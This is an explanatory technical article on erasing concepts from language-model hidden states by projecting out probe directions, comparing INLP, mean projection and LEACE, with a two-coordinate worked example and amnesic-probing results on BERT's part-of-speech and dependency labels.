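# Erasing a concept by projecting out a probe direction, and why the effect on model behaviour varies by method

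## How projecting out a probe direction works

Projecting out a probe direction is a way to delete one piece of information from a language model while it runs. Researchers use it to test whether a model relies on some property of its input, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb. They look for a direction in the model's internal vectors that separates the two cases, remove each vector's component along that direction, let the model finish running, and measure how its output changes.

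Projecting out a direction was first used to reduce bias in word embeddings, the fixed vectors that older language software assigned to words. In 2016, Bolukbasi and colleagues used the differences between word pairs such as "he" and "she" to find a gender direction, then removed it from the embeddings. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) replaced the hand-picked pairs with trained classifiers. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) applied the method to BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, to test which grammatical properties BERT uses when it predicts words. The results of later experiments have often conflicted, and much of the disagreement comes from choices that the basic formula leaves open, above all how to find the direction.

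### Hidden states and probes

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces one vector per token, called the hidden state. This vector has 768 numbers in the base version of BERT. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) examines newer models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, whose hidden states have several thousand numbers. In those models, the hidden state is the sum of the token's input embedding and everything the attention and feed-forward blocks have added up to that layer. Later layers compute from these vectors, so editing them can affect the output.

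A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property from hidden states. For a yes-or-no property, a linear probe predicts "yes" when w·h + b is positive, where h is the hidden state, w is a vector with one weight for each coordinate of h, and b is a constant. The probe direction, ŵ, is w scaled to length one, since only the direction of w matters for erasure. For a property with many values, such as part of speech, the probe has one weight vector for each value, and these vectors form the rows of a matrix W.

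High probe accuracy shows that a property can be read from the hidden state, but not that the model uses it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, point out that a hidden state can contain leftovers of earlier processing that no later layer uses, and that a probe may succeed by detecting a correlate of the property, such as word frequency instead of part of speech. Hewitt and Liang (2019) showed that probes can beat chance on labels with no linguistic meaning, and Ravichander and colleagues (2020) showed that models encode linguistic properties even when the task does not require them. Elazar and colleagues built their method on both results. Since accuracy cannot show whether the model uses a property, they proposed removing the property and observing what happens.

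### The projection formula

For a single direction, the edit replaces each hidden state h by

h' = h − (h·ŵ)ŵ.

The product h·ŵ measures how far h extends along the probe direction. Multiplying it by ŵ gives the component of h along that direction, and subtracting this component from h gives h'. Since ŵ has length one, h'·ŵ = h·ŵ − h·ŵ = 0. The probe's total is therefore b for every token, so its prediction no longer varies. Barez and colleagues write the same formula with an unscaled w and divide by its squared length.

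The vectors that satisfy w·h = 0 make up the probe's nullspace, a flat surface through the origin at right angles to w. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, a 2024 philosophical survey of interpretability, defines the nullspace as the set of activations for which the probe makes the same constant prediction. Many vectors on that surface would disable the probe equally well, and the formula picks the one nearest to the original h. Ravfogel and colleagues defend the orthogonal projection on the ground that it disturbs distances least among the projections onto this nullspace.

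To remove several directions at once, a researcher first finds vectors u₁, …, u_k of length one, at right angles to each other, that span the same space, and then subtracts every component:

h' = h − (h·u₁)u₁ − … − (h·u_k)u_k.

The probe directions must be at right angles to each other, because two directions usually overlap and subtracting both components would remove the shared part twice. If the two coincide, the result is h − 2(h·ŵ)ŵ, a mirror image of h that still contains all the information the probe uses. INLP (iterative nullspace projection), the procedure of *Null It Out*, trains a probe, projects out its direction and repeats. This avoids the double subtraction because each new probe trains on vectors that have already lost the earlier directions, and Ravfogel and colleagues prove that its direction is then orthogonal to them. *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (2023)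 can therefore write the whole edit as I − (R₀ + … + Rₙ), where I is the identity matrix and each R is the projection onto the directions from one round.

"Projecting out ŵ", "projecting along ŵ" and "projecting onto the nullspace of ŵ" all mean the edit above, which keeps the part of h orthogonal to ŵ. The similar phrase "projecting onto ŵ" means the opposite edit, which keeps (h·ŵ)ŵ and discards the rest. In a 768-dimensional hidden state, the first edit keeps 767 dimensions and the second keeps one. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (Guerner, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives a separate test for each edit. If P is the matrix that projects onto the orthogonal part, erasure requires Ph to contain no information about the concept, and encapsulation requires (I − P)h, the part inside the concept subspace, to contain all of it.

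### Where the direction comes from

The formula works for any ŵ. What it removes depends on which one the researcher supplies, and the usual candidates answer to different definitions.

Ravfogel and colleagues used a support vector machine, a classifier that finds the boundary with the widest gap between the two classes. The direction w is perpendicular to that boundary, and only points near the gap or on the wrong side of it determine w. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) object to this in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, using two datasets whose classes have the same outlines but different arrangements of points inside them. The support vector machine returns the same w for both, but projecting it out mixes the classes well in one dataset and leaves them easy to separate with a new line in the other.

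Logistic regression fits the probability of each class, so in principle every point has some influence on w. In large models, though, the resulting direction can be close to that of a support vector machine. Sadeghi and Becker note that when there are fewer examples than dimensions and the classes are separable, a logistic probe tends toward the maximum-margin direction as the penalty on its weights goes to zero.

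Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) needs no iterative training. Its direction is Σ⁻¹Δμ, where Δμ = μ₁ − μ₀ is the difference between the average hidden states of the two classes and Σ is the within-class covariance, a matrix describing how the coordinates vary, separately and together, among examples of the same class. This direction maximizes the ratio of between-class to within-class variance in the score w·h. If both classes are Gaussian with the same covariance, no probe of any kind separates them better, and logistic regression arrives at the same direction given enough data. In practice Σ often has no inverse, because a few thousand examples may not span all of the hidden state's several thousand dimensions, so researchers add a multiple of the identity matrix to Σ before inverting it.

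The mean difference is Δμ without the correction for spread. Haghighatkhah and colleagues call projecting it out "mean projection" and use n − 1 directions for a property with n classes. Every example counts equally toward the mean difference, so a few outliers can skew it.

LDA and the mean difference give the same direction when hidden states spread equally in all directions within each class. They differ when coordinates correlate, because a probe can then improve its accuracy by using one coordinate to cancel noise in another. This helps detection but causes trouble for erasure, because defeating every linear probe requires making the class means equal. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues proved in *LEACE* (2023) that no linear probe can achieve a lower loss than a constant guess if and only if all classes have the same mean. The paper also introduced the edit of that name, which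 defeats every linear probe while changing hidden states as little as possible.

A linear probe's average score over a class equals its score at the class mean. With any convex loss, such as the cross-entropy used in logistic regression, the probe's average loss is therefore at least as high as it would be if every example sat at its class mean. If the class means coincide, the probe can't do better than a constant guess. Projecting out the unit probe direction ŵ changes the difference between the class means from Δμ to Δμ − (Δμ·ŵ)ŵ, which is zero only if ŵ points along Δμ or directly against it. Projecting out any other single direction leaves some linear information about the property, even if the probe was accurate.

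### From a change in behaviour to use

Amnesic probing compares a model's behaviour before and after the edit to infer whether it uses the erased property. The model's weights stay frozen, because a retrained model could learn to compensate and would no longer be the model under study. Elazar and colleagues reason that if a model uses a property for a task, removing that property should make the model worse at the task. If removal has little or no effect, they conclude that the property contributes little to how the model does the task.

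To infer from a model's performance after the edit whether it uses a property, the edit must be complete, removing the property from the hidden states, and selective, removing little else. If performance falls, the conclusion that the model uses the property depends mainly on selectivity. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) note in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* that an imprecise removal method makes it impossible to determine whether the drop comes from losing the target property or something else removed with it. Concluding from stable performance that the model ignores the property depends on completeness. Even complete removal at one place in the network may not be enough, because, as Barez and colleagues observe, redundant copies or another pathway can preserve the behaviour.

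A concept can remain in a model's representations even after a linear probe fails to detect it. Projection targets only linear probes, but the later layers of a language model are nonlinear and may still be able to use what remains. In the word-embedding experiments of Ravfogel and colleagues, 35 rounds of INLP reduced a linear support vector machine's accuracy at telling male-biased from female-biased words from 100% to 49.3%. A neural network with one small hidden layer still recovered gender from the same edited vectors with 85.0% accuracy. Haghighatkhah and colleagues repeated the test with mean projection, which also removed gender by the linear criterion, but their nonlinear classifier still reached 81.6% accuracy.

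The literature also suggests that projection is less selective than the definition of the nullspace implies. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) cites three earlier works which suggest that linear methods remove information the task needs along with the concept. Guerner and colleagues use the word "stability" for the requirement that information unrelated to the concept survive, and they show that this requirement can conflict with removing the concept completely. Their toy language has two verbs, "goes", which occurs only in the singular (70% of the time), and "walk", which occurs only in the plural (30%). If a researcher deletes the exact direction that encodes grammatical number, the identity of the verb still reveals all 0.88 bits of information about number. Removing that information would mean deleting the verb too, which stability forbids. Guerner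 and colleagues therefore score the edit against a hypothetical distribution in which number and verb vary independently. Elazar and colleagues instead use controls in which they remove the same number of random directions or give the property back to the model, and their BERT experiments show how much the conclusions depend on those comparisons.

### A worked example with two coordinates

Both premises can fail, even in a two-dimensional example that can be checked by hand. Let each hidden state be h = (x, y), and let the property have two equally common classes, A and B, each with a Gaussian distribution. Class A has mean (1, 0) and class B has mean (−1, 0). Within each class, x and y have variance 1 and covariance 0.8. The mean of x differs between the classes, but y has the same distribution in both, so no classifier that uses only y can exceed 50% accuracy.

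The mean difference is Δμ = (2, 0). Used as a probe, it classifies points by the sign of x. Each class mean lies one standard deviation from the boundary, so the accuracy is Φ(1), about 84%, where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z.

The LDA direction does better. The determinant of Σ is 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, so Σ⁻¹Δμ = (2/0.36)·(1, −0.8). Only the direction matters, so the probe can score each point as x − 0.8y. The class averages of this score are 1 and −1, as before, but its variance is 1 + 0.64 − 2(0.8)(0.8) = 0.36, which gives a standard deviation of 0.6. The means now lie 1/0.6 = 1.67 standard deviations from the boundary, and accuracy rises to Φ(1.67), or about 95%, the highest possible for any classifier on these data. Accuracy improves because the probe uses y to estimate the noise in x and subtracts it.

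Now project out the LDA direction. The squared length of (1, −0.8) is 1.64, and the formula gives

h' = h − [(x − 0.8y)/1.64]·(1, −0.8) = [(0.8x + y)/1.64]·(0.8, 1).

Every edited vector lies on the line through (0.8, 1), and its position on that line depends on the score 0.8x + y. The score averages 0.8 in class A and −0.8 in class B. Its variance within each class is 0.64 + 1 + 2(0.8)(0.8) = 2.92, so its standard deviation is 1.71. A new probe trained on the edited vectors therefore reaches an accuracy of Φ(0.8/1.71) = Φ(0.47), or about 68%. The original LDA probe now performs at chance, so someone who checked only that probe would wrongly conclude that the erasure had worked.

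Projecting out the mean difference gives h' = (0, y). Since y has the same distribution in both classes, every probe, linear or not, stands at 50%. (Nonlinear probes fail here only because the clouds have the same shape; the word embeddings above show that real data need not be so obliging.)

The strength of the correlation has a fairly small effect. With a covariance of 0.3 instead of 0.8, the figure after the LDA projection is 60%, and it approaches 69% as the covariance approaches 1. It falls to 50% only at zero covariance, where the LDA direction and the mean difference coincide.

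A frozen model cannot train a new probe, so its behaviour depends on what its existing components compute from the edited vectors. The table shows how often the output matches the class for three fixed components: one takes the sign of x, one takes the sign of y, and one computes the LDA score.

| | Before the edit | LDA direction removed | Mean difference removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| New linear probe, trained after the edit | 95% | 68% | 50% |
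| Frozen reader of x − 0.8y | 95% | 50% | 50% |
| Frozen reader of x | 84% | 68% | 50% |
| Frozen reader of y | 50% | 68% | 50% |

Surprisingly, the edit meant to erase the class adds information about it to the input of the reader of y, which contained none before. That input is now (0.8x + y)/1.64, or roughly 0.49x + 0.61y, and the x term carries information about the class. This happens because the projection has to change both coordinates to cancel x − 0.8y, and it changes y by an amount that depends on x.

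Suppose that y represents something unrelated to the class and that the model's output depends only on the sign of y, so the model does not use the class. The LDA projection still flips the output on nearly one token in five, and an experimenter who measured this change would have grounds, under the rule of amnesic probing, to conclude that the model uses the class. Projecting out the mean difference leaves the output unchanged. If the output depends on x instead, the model loses 16 points of accuracy on the class under the LDA projection and 34 under the mean-difference projection, so the LDA projection understates the model's reliance on the class by about half.

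The LDA projection changes the hidden states less than the mean-difference projection does, but it is also worse at erasing the class. The average squared length of the hidden states is 3. The LDA projection reduces it by 0.83 and the mean-difference projection reduces it by 2, because setting x to zero also discards the variation of x within each class. The model may use that variation for other purposes. LEACE would keep part of it by setting x to 0.8y, the value predicted from y. A second round of probing and projection after the LDA edit, as in INLP, would remove the one remaining direction and reduce every hidden state to (0, 0). No probe could then read the class, but y would be lost too.

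## Removing part of speech and syntax from BERT

In the two-coordinate example, a second round of INLP emptied the hidden state. BERT's hidden states have 768 coordinates, but grammatical properties can have more than 40 classes, and INLP can remove one direction per class in each round. The first amnesic probing experiments removed hundreds of directions this way. A 2025 replication removed more, and for two properties, removing INLP's directions did less damage than removing the random directions intended as a control.

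### INLP step by step

Ravfogel and colleagues begin with hidden states labelled for the property and then repeat four steps:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property from the current states.
2. Add its weight vectors to the set of directions to remove. A yes-or-no property contributes one vector per round, and a property with k classes contributes k.
3. Project the original states onto the space orthogonal to the whole set.
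4. Train a new classifier on the result, and stop when it does no better than always guessing the commonest class.

Step 3 goes back to the original states because rounding errors build up when a program multiplies one round's projection by the next.

INLP repeats the projection because many directions each carry part of the property. In their word-embedding experiments, Ravfogel and colleagues compared ten rounds of INLP with removing ten hand-picked directions, such as the difference between "woman" and "man". A linear classifier still separated male-biased from female-biased words with 80.7% accuracy after the hand-picked removal, but with only 54.4% after INLP.

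Later rounds of INLP have less of the property left to find. Haghighatkhah and colleagues reran the experiment and found that a single mean projection brought the classifier down to 50.6%, while INLP needed 14 rounds to reach that level. Over the full 35 rounds, INLP also raised the correlation between the embeddings' similarity scores and human judgements from 0.373 to 0.489. Most of the rise came between the 8th and 14th rounds, when gender was already close to unreadable, which is evidence against the explanation that INLP had removed subtle traces of gender. One mean projection followed by 34 random projections gave almost the same correlation, 0.478 on average, so the late rounds of INLP were acting much like random projections. They also disturbed unrelated words. Of the 120 nearest neighbours of 40 randomly chosen words, INLP changed 43 and mean projection changed 8.

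### The original amnesic probing experiments

Elazar and colleagues studied six properties in the base version of BERT, using two annotated collections of English text. A dependency label names a word's grammatical relation to the word it depends on, such as subject or object. Coarse part-of-speech tags sort words into 12 categories, such as noun and verb, and fine tags use 45. The other three labels mark named entities, the beginnings of phrases, and the ends of phrases.

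The main experiments edit the output of BERT's last layer, so only the word-prediction component receives the edited states. Elazar and colleagues treat this component as a matrix that scores each word in the vocabulary by a dot product with the hidden state. The edited states therefore don't pass through any nonlinear layers that might recover an erased property.

They measured how often BERT predicts the correct word in two settings. In the unmasked setting, BERT reads the whole sentence, including the word it has to predict. This is close to copying, and BERT gets 94.12% of words right on the part-of-speech and dependency data. In the masked setting, a placeholder hides the word, as in BERT's training, and accuracy is 56.98%.

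Almost any edit lowers accuracy somewhat, so Elazar and colleagues use a random-direction control, in which they repeat the measurement after removing the same number of randomly chosen directions. If INLP does more damage than the control, they conclude that it removed directions that matter for the task. Otherwise, they conclude there is no evidence that the model uses the property.

The gold-label test checks whether INLP also removes features that merely correlate with the property, such as a word's position in the sentence. Elazar and colleagues attach a 32-number vector representing the correct label to each edited state, and train the prediction layer to use it while the rest of BERT stays frozen. If accuracy doesn't recover, INLP has removed something that the label cannot replace. If it does, losing the label is enough to account for the damage. Elazar and colleagues acknowledge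 that recovery is weaker evidence, since INLP may have removed unrelated information that the model doesn't need once it has the label.

Their unmasked results, in percent, were as follows.

| Property | Classes | Directions removed | Accuracy before | After INLP | After random control | With gold labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 41 | 738 | 94.12 | 7.05 | 12.31 | 73.78 |
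| Fine part of speech | 45 | 585 | 94.12 | 12.31 | 56.47 | 92.68 |
| Coarse part of speech | 12 | 264 | 94.12 | 61.92 | 89.65 | 97.26 |
| Named entity | 19 | 133 | 94.00 | 83.14 | 92.56 | 96.06 |
| Phrase start | 2 | 36 | 94.00 | 94.21 | 93.75 | 96.96 |
| Phrase end | 2 | 22 | 94.00 | 94.32 | 93.86 | 96.93 |

Elazar and colleagues concluded that BERT uses dependency labels, part of speech and named entities to predict words, but does not use phrase boundaries at this point in the network. Linear probes could identify phrase boundaries with 83% to 85% accuracy, yet removing the boundary information slightly improved word prediction. Across the six properties, probe accuracy did not correlate significantly with how much removing a property harmed word prediction. This lack of correlation was the paper's main argument against inferring that a model uses a property because a probe can detect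 it.

Even in these figures, the evidence for dependency labels was weak. The control alone lowered BERT's accuracy from 94% by 82 points, INLP lowered it by only 5 more, and providing the gold labels did not fully restore it. Elazar and colleagues attribute this partly to the large number of directions removed. In the masked setting, INLP removed 820 directions for dependency labels, and accuracy fell to 4.67% under both INLP and its control.

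### Mean projection and LEACE on the same properties

INLP remained widely used after gentler methods such as mean projection and LEACE appeared. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues counted 125 citations of INLP since 2024 in papers that mention neither alternative, so they repeated the amnesic probing procedure with all three methods on dependency labels and on fine and coarse part-of-speech labels.

Their version of mean projection takes the average hidden state of each class and subtracts the average of all the other hidden states. This gives one direction per class (41, 45 and 12), whereas Haghighatkhah and colleagues use n − 1 directions for n classes. The two versions remove the same subspace. Each direction is a multiple of the difference between the class mean and the overall mean. These differences add up to zero when weighted by class size, so one of the n directions is redundant. LEACE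 also makes the class means equal, but changes the hidden states less.

The table gives the unmasked results in percent. The control for each method removes as many random directions as the method itself.

| Property | Method | Directions | Word prediction | Random control | Probe accuracy | With gold labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | None | 0 | 94.12 | – | 76.77 | – |
| | INLP | 779 | 8.74 | 4.67 | 9.73 | 87.06 |
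| | Mean projection | 41 | 79.49 | 93.98 | 14.33 | 96.75 |
| | LEACE | 41 | 86.82 | 93.71 | 14.33 | 96.58 |
| Fine part of speech | None | 0 | 94.12 | – | 90.04 | – |
| | INLP | 765 | 14.60 | 4.86 | 10.79 | 92.23 |
| | Mean projection | 45 | 65.39 | 93.85 | 16.66 | 96.81 |
| | LEACE | 45 | 70.96 | 94.01 | 16.28 | 96.83 |
| Coarse part of speech | None | 0 | 94.12 | – | 92.44 | – |
| | INLP | 240 | 72.95 | 90.21 | 33.91 | 96.56 |
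| | Mean projection | 12 | 86.87 | 94.05 | 24.06 | 96.80 |
| | LEACE | 12 | 90.18 | 93.95 | 25.87 | 96.79 |

By the probe's measure, all three methods work. Always guessing the commonest class would score 11.44%, 13.22% and 31.76% on the three properties, and every edit brings the probe to within about eight points of that. Some scores fall below the constant guess, which means that the probe's training did not even settle on the best available guess. Gaps of a few points either way are therefore too noisy to rank the methods. (Elazar and colleagues said only that probes fell to this baseline after INLP, and Dobrzeniecka and colleagues added the measurements.)

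Mean projection and LEACE damage BERT's word prediction more than their controls do for all three properties, but INLP does so only for coarse part of speech. For dependency labels and fine part of speech, BERT predicts words better after INLP than after the removal of equally many random directions. By Elazar and colleagues' rule, those two INLP results give no evidence that BERT uses either property, while the mean projection and LEACE results indicate that it uses both.

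Removing dependency labels lowers BERT's score by 85 points with INLP, but by only 15 with mean projection and 7 with LEACE. Dependency labels look more important than fine part of speech with INLP, but less important with the other two methods. Elazar and colleagues had warned against using their results to rank properties, because INLP removes a different number of directions for each property.

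The masked setting leads to the same conclusions. BERT starts at 56.98%, and removing fine part of speech lowers it to 34.20% with mean projection and 37.60% with LEACE, while their controls stay above 56%. INLP lowers it to 13.94%, but its control falls further, to 4.67%.

### Why the INLP result flips

The conclusion about fine part of speech reversed between the two studies, even though INLP's effect hardly changed. Accuracy after INLP was 12.31% in the original and 14.60% in the replication, while accuracy after the control was 56.47% in the original and 4.86% in the replication.

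The number of directions is the number of rounds times the number of classes. The original study ran 13 rounds on 45 classes, which makes 585 directions and leaves the control with 183 of BERT's 768 dimensions. The replication needed 17 rounds, or 765 directions, which left its control with three dimensions. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues attribute the additional rounds to chance factors in training the classifiers, such as the starting weights. The four extra rounds changed INLP's results little, but the performance of the control it is compared with collapsed. For dependency labels, one extra round, from 18 to 19, reversed the order of the two.

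The control's accuracy is 4.67% whenever it removes more than 768 random directions, as it does with 820 in the original masked experiment and with 779 and 900 in the replication. That many random directions span the whole 768-dimensional space, so removing them turns every hidden state into the zero vector. The prediction layer then presumably gives the same word for every token and is right about one time in 21.

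INLP itself usually stops short of this because its directions overlap. Elazar and colleagues assumed that each round lowers the rank of the data, the number of independent dimensions that the hidden states occupy, by the number of classes. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues measured the rank on their test set and found that it fell by less. It started at 739, and the 779 directions for dependency labels lowered it by 629, while the 765 for fine part of speech lowered it by 617. These figures are approximate, because mean projection seemed to raise the rank by 17 for coarse part of speech, which no projection can do in exact arithmetic. Still, they suggest that INLP left more than 100 dimensions in place where its control left three or none, even though the two edits were matched on the number of directions.

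The cosine similarity between hidden states before and after the edit supports the same conclusion. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues report the average, which is 1 when an edit leaves a vector's direction unchanged and 0 when the old and new vectors are at right angles. INLP averaged 0.31 for dependency labels and 0.37 for fine part of speech, while the controls averaged −0.04 and 0.05. For coarse part of speech, INLP and its control were close, at 0.80 and 0.83. Coarse part of speech is therefore the only property on which INLP had a reasonably fair test, and INLP did more damage than its control there in both studies.

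INLP's failure on the other two properties is thus a failure of the measurement and is not evidence against BERT using them. Elazar and colleagues also plotted masked accuracy after each round and found that it fell more steeply with INLP than with random directions. INLP would therefore have passed if the experimenter had stopped early, but could fail if they continued until the probe reached its baseline.

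### How demanding the two controls are

When a method removes only a few directions, the random-direction control has the opposite weakness and is easy to beat. A random direction in a 768-dimensional space holds on average 1/768 of a vector's squared length, so removing k of them leaves a cosine of about √((768 − k)/768). For 41 directions this is 0.97, which matches what Dobrzeniecka and colleagues measured. Mean projection on dependency labels gave a cosine of 0.83. For an orthogonal projection, the cosine equals the fraction of the vector's length that remains, so mean projection removed about 31% of the squared length, while its control removed about 5%. Some of the additional damage could come from the size of the change alone.

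By a rough check of the published numbers, the size of the change cannot account for the drops in BERT's performance, so the choice of directions must matter. Removing the 240 random directions used as INLP's control for coarse part of speech left a cosine of 0.83 and lowered performance by only 4 points. Mean projection on dependency labels left the same cosine but lowered performance by 15 points. LEACE on fine part of speech made a smaller change, leaving a cosine of 0.95, but lowered performance by 23 points.

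The information INLP removes may still matter for reasons other than grammar. In an appendix, Elazar and colleagues ran INLP on meaningless labels arbitrarily assigned to words, following a test that Hewitt and Liang had designed for probes. Accuracy fell faster than when they removed random directions, though more slowly than when they removed the real properties. They rejected this as a control because separating arbitrary groups of words requires information about word identity, which a word predictor needs. But the result also shows that even directions fitted to meaningless labels can do more harm than random ones. Random directions are therefore a weak comparison for a method that removes 41 carefully chosen directions. Haghighatkhah and colleagues used a somewhat stricter comparison in their embedding tests, drawing random directions in proportion to how much the data vary along them,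 but neither BERT study did this.

The gold-label test also favours mean projection and LEACE, though by less than it first appears. With labels restored, accuracy is about 97% for both methods on every property, while for INLP it is 87%, 92% or 97%, depending on the property. The label gives even an unedited model new information, so that model's 94.12% accuracy without labels is not the right ceiling. Elazar and colleagues found that adding labels to unedited states raised accuracy by 3 to 4 points, so 97% is close to full recovery.

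The retrained prediction layer complicates the comparison because it can recover information that the frozen layer can't use. After INLP removes fine part of speech, the frozen layer gets 14.60% of words right, and a newly trained layer with access to the labels gets 92.23%. A tag from a set of 45 can't identify a word among tens of thousands, so the edited states must still have contained most of each word's identity. When INLP had removed that information too, as with dependency labels in the original masked experiment, retraining with the gold labels raised accuracy only from 4.67% to 20.46%. The test barely distinguishes the three methods in the masked replication, where their scores for each property lie within about 3 points of each other.

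Dobrzeniecka and colleagues also report that adding labels raises accuracy by 81 to 97 points. The final accuracies are more informative than these gains, because they had to change the prediction layer to make room for the labels. This change alone lowered accuracy without labels to below 6%, even for edits that otherwise leave BERT above 80%.

### Which words suffer

If an edit removes part of speech and little else, it should lower accuracy most on words that grammar nearly determines. Elazar and colleagues tested this in the masked setting by removing coarse part of speech and measuring accuracy for each category. Accuracy fell from 78% to 4% on conjunctions, from 96% to 19% on particles, and from 82% to 17% on determiners, such as "the" and "a". It fell by only 9 points on nouns and 12 on verbs. The random control left accuracy on determiners and particles almost unchanged.

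The errors fit the same explanation. After the edit, BERT replaced "and" with "rotate" and "of" with "say". It predicted a noun or a verb for 3,982 of 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks, up from 200 before the edit. If the edit had only blurred the hidden states, there would be no obvious reason for BERT to replace function words with content words. These errors are better evidence that BERT uses part of speech than the overall fall in accuracy is, and they come from the property on which INLP and its control disturbed the states about equally.

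In a second experiment, Elazar and colleagues removed one distinction at a time, such as noun against everything else, with 60 rounds of INLP for each. Removing the determiner distinction lowered overall accuracy the most, by 5.9 points, and removing the adjective distinction lowered it the least, by 1.0. The random controls lowered it by at most 0.9 points, so the drop for adjectives is barely larger than a random control can produce.

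The 2025 comparison repeats the breakdown with two gentler methods, mean projection and LEACE. Both still cut accuracy on determiners by 68 points and on pronouns by 50. Accuracy on nouns falls only 5 points with mean projection, compared with 16 with INLP. Accuracy on verbs falls 10 points with INLP but doesn't change with either gentler method. These differences would be expected if INLP damaged nouns and verbs by removing unrelated information. Particles don't fit this explanation as well, because they are function words like determiners and pronouns, yet accuracy on them falls 44 points with INLP and not at all with the other two methods.

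These figures seem to be based on very few words. Every conjunction score is a multiple of 20, which is what a sample of five conjunctions would give, and the percentages for the other categories are consistent with a sample of a few hundred tokens. The accuracies before the edit, 54% for nouns and 42% for verbs, also look like those of masked BERT rather than the unmasked model in the main comparison. The drop for determiners is large enough to take seriously, but the results for particles and conjunctions could change if a few sentences were different.

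### Limits of the comparison

Dobrzeniecka and colleagues tested one model and three properties. They report a single run of each experiment but say repeated runs gave similar results. They warn that outliers can make mean projection leave some of the property behind or damage something else. They recommend always running the control tests and, if these reveal a problem, removing outliers before computing the means.

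They could not obtain the data for named entities and phrase boundaries. They think this matters little, because INLP had given no clear result on those properties and the other methods could hardly do worse. That is reasonable for phrase boundaries, where neither INLP nor its control changed accuracy by more than a fraction of a point in the unmasked setting. It is less convincing for named entities, where INLP cut accuracy to 83.14% while the control stayed at 92.56%. The original study therefore did find a clear effect on named entities, and INLP removed only 133 directions to produce it, so neither the edit nor its control came close to removing the whole hidden state. Whether mean projection or LEACE would reproduce that effect remains untested.

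## LEACE: erasing part of speech from every linear probe

After both mean projection and LEACE, probes on BERT performed about as well as a constant guess, but BERT predicted words better after LEACE than after mean projection for all three properties. Both edits make the class means equal, and Belrose and colleagues proved in *LEACE* that any edit must do this to prevent every linear probe from beating a constant guess. Many edits meet this condition, and a frozen model can respond differently to each.

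### Why the class means must be equal

The first half of the proof, given earlier with the definition of the mean difference, shows that no linear probe has an advantage when the class means are equal. The other half shows that some linear probe always has an advantage when the means are unequal. Belrose and colleagues prove this second half for a family of losses, and the calculation for cross-entropy is short.

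Take the best constant guess, which gives each class i a probability equal to its frequency pᵢ. Let μ be the average of all hidden states and μᵢ the average for class i. Now let the probe have a weight vector for class i, starting from zero. The slope of the average loss with respect to that vector is

pᵢ(μ − μᵢ).

If μᵢ differs from μ, the slope is not zero, so a small step against it gives the probe a lower loss than the constant guess. The constant guess is therefore optimal only when every class mean equals μ.

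The covariance between the hidden state and the label for class i is pᵢ(μᵢ − μ), which is the same vector with its sign reversed. The class means are therefore equal exactly when the covariances between hidden states and labels are all zero, and the covariances are easier to work with. A linear edit h' = Ph + b, where P is a matrix and b a constant vector, multiplies each covariance by P. It erases the property exactly when P maps every difference μᵢ − μ to zero.

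This condition partly explains INLP's trouble with the 45 part-of-speech tags in BERT. The differences between class means span at most 44 dimensions, and removing them would hide part of speech from every linear probe. INLP achieves this only when its probe directions cover the same space.

The theorem is about a probe's loss, so a linear threshold can still have better-than-chance accuracy after a perfect linear erasure. Suppose the hidden state is a single number and two classes are equally common. In class A the number is −1 two-thirds of the time and 2 otherwise, and in class B the signs are reversed. Both means are zero, so logistic regression learns a weight of zero. But the rule "negative means A" is correct two-thirds of the time. Training a probe with a convex loss would not find this rule, though a component of a frozen model might apply it.

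### Finding the smallest edit

The equal-means condition determines only what P must discard. Among the edits that satisfy it, LEACE uses the one with the smallest average squared distance between h' and h.

The derivation begins with whitening, a change of coordinates that makes the coordinates uncorrelated and gives each a variance of 1. Whitening subtracts the mean μ from each hidden state and multiplies the result by W = Σ^(−1/2), where Σ is the covariance of all the hidden states, with the classes pooled. The whitened axes can then be rotated so that only the first few covary with the labels. A property with k classes needs at most k − 1 such axes.

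Each coordinate of the original and edited hidden states is a weighted sum of these new coordinates. Because the new coordinates are uncorrelated and have variance 1, the average squared change in a hidden-state coordinate equals the sum of the squared differences between its old and new weights. Erasure requires a weight of zero on every new coordinate that covaries with the labels. Leaving the other weights unchanged minimizes the edit. These weights minimize the change in each coordinate of h separately, so they remain optimal even if some coordinates of h count more than others in measuring distance.

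Written as one formula, the edit is

h' = h − W⁻¹QW(h − μ),

where Q is the orthogonal projection onto the whitened covariances between hidden states and labels. In words, LEACE whitens the centred state, finds the part that covaries with the labels, converts that part back to the original coordinates and subtracts it. When Σ has no inverse, Belrose and colleagues use a pseudoinverse, which leaves alone any direction in which the hidden states do not vary.

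For a yes-or-no property, only one independent covariance is left, and it is a multiple of the mean difference Δμ. Since W times W is Σ⁻¹, the formula simplifies to

h' = h − Δμ (Σ⁻¹Δμ)ᵀ(h − μ) / (ΔμᵀΣ⁻¹Δμ).

The vector Σ⁻¹Δμ is the LDA direction. LDA normally uses the covariance within each class, while LEACE uses the covariance of all the hidden states together, but with two classes this changes only the length of Σ⁻¹Δμ, which cancels out of the fraction. The LDA score therefore determines how far LEACE moves each hidden state along the mean difference. The two orthogonal projections use the same direction to compute the score and to move the hidden state.

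| Edit | Score that sets the size of the change | Direction of the change | Class means afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projecting out the LDA direction | LDA score | LDA direction | Usually unequal |
| Mean projection | Score along the mean difference | Mean difference | Equal |
| LEACE | LDA score | Mean difference | Equal |

### The worked example again

In the two-coordinate example, the LDA score is x − 0.8y, and the mean difference (2, 0) has a score of 2. LEACE therefore gives

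h' = (x, y) − (2, 0)(x − 0.8y)/2 = (0.8y, y),

while mean projection gives (0, y). Neither result contains any information about the class. LEACE changes x by x − 0.8y, for a mean squared change of 1.36, compared with 2 for mean projection.

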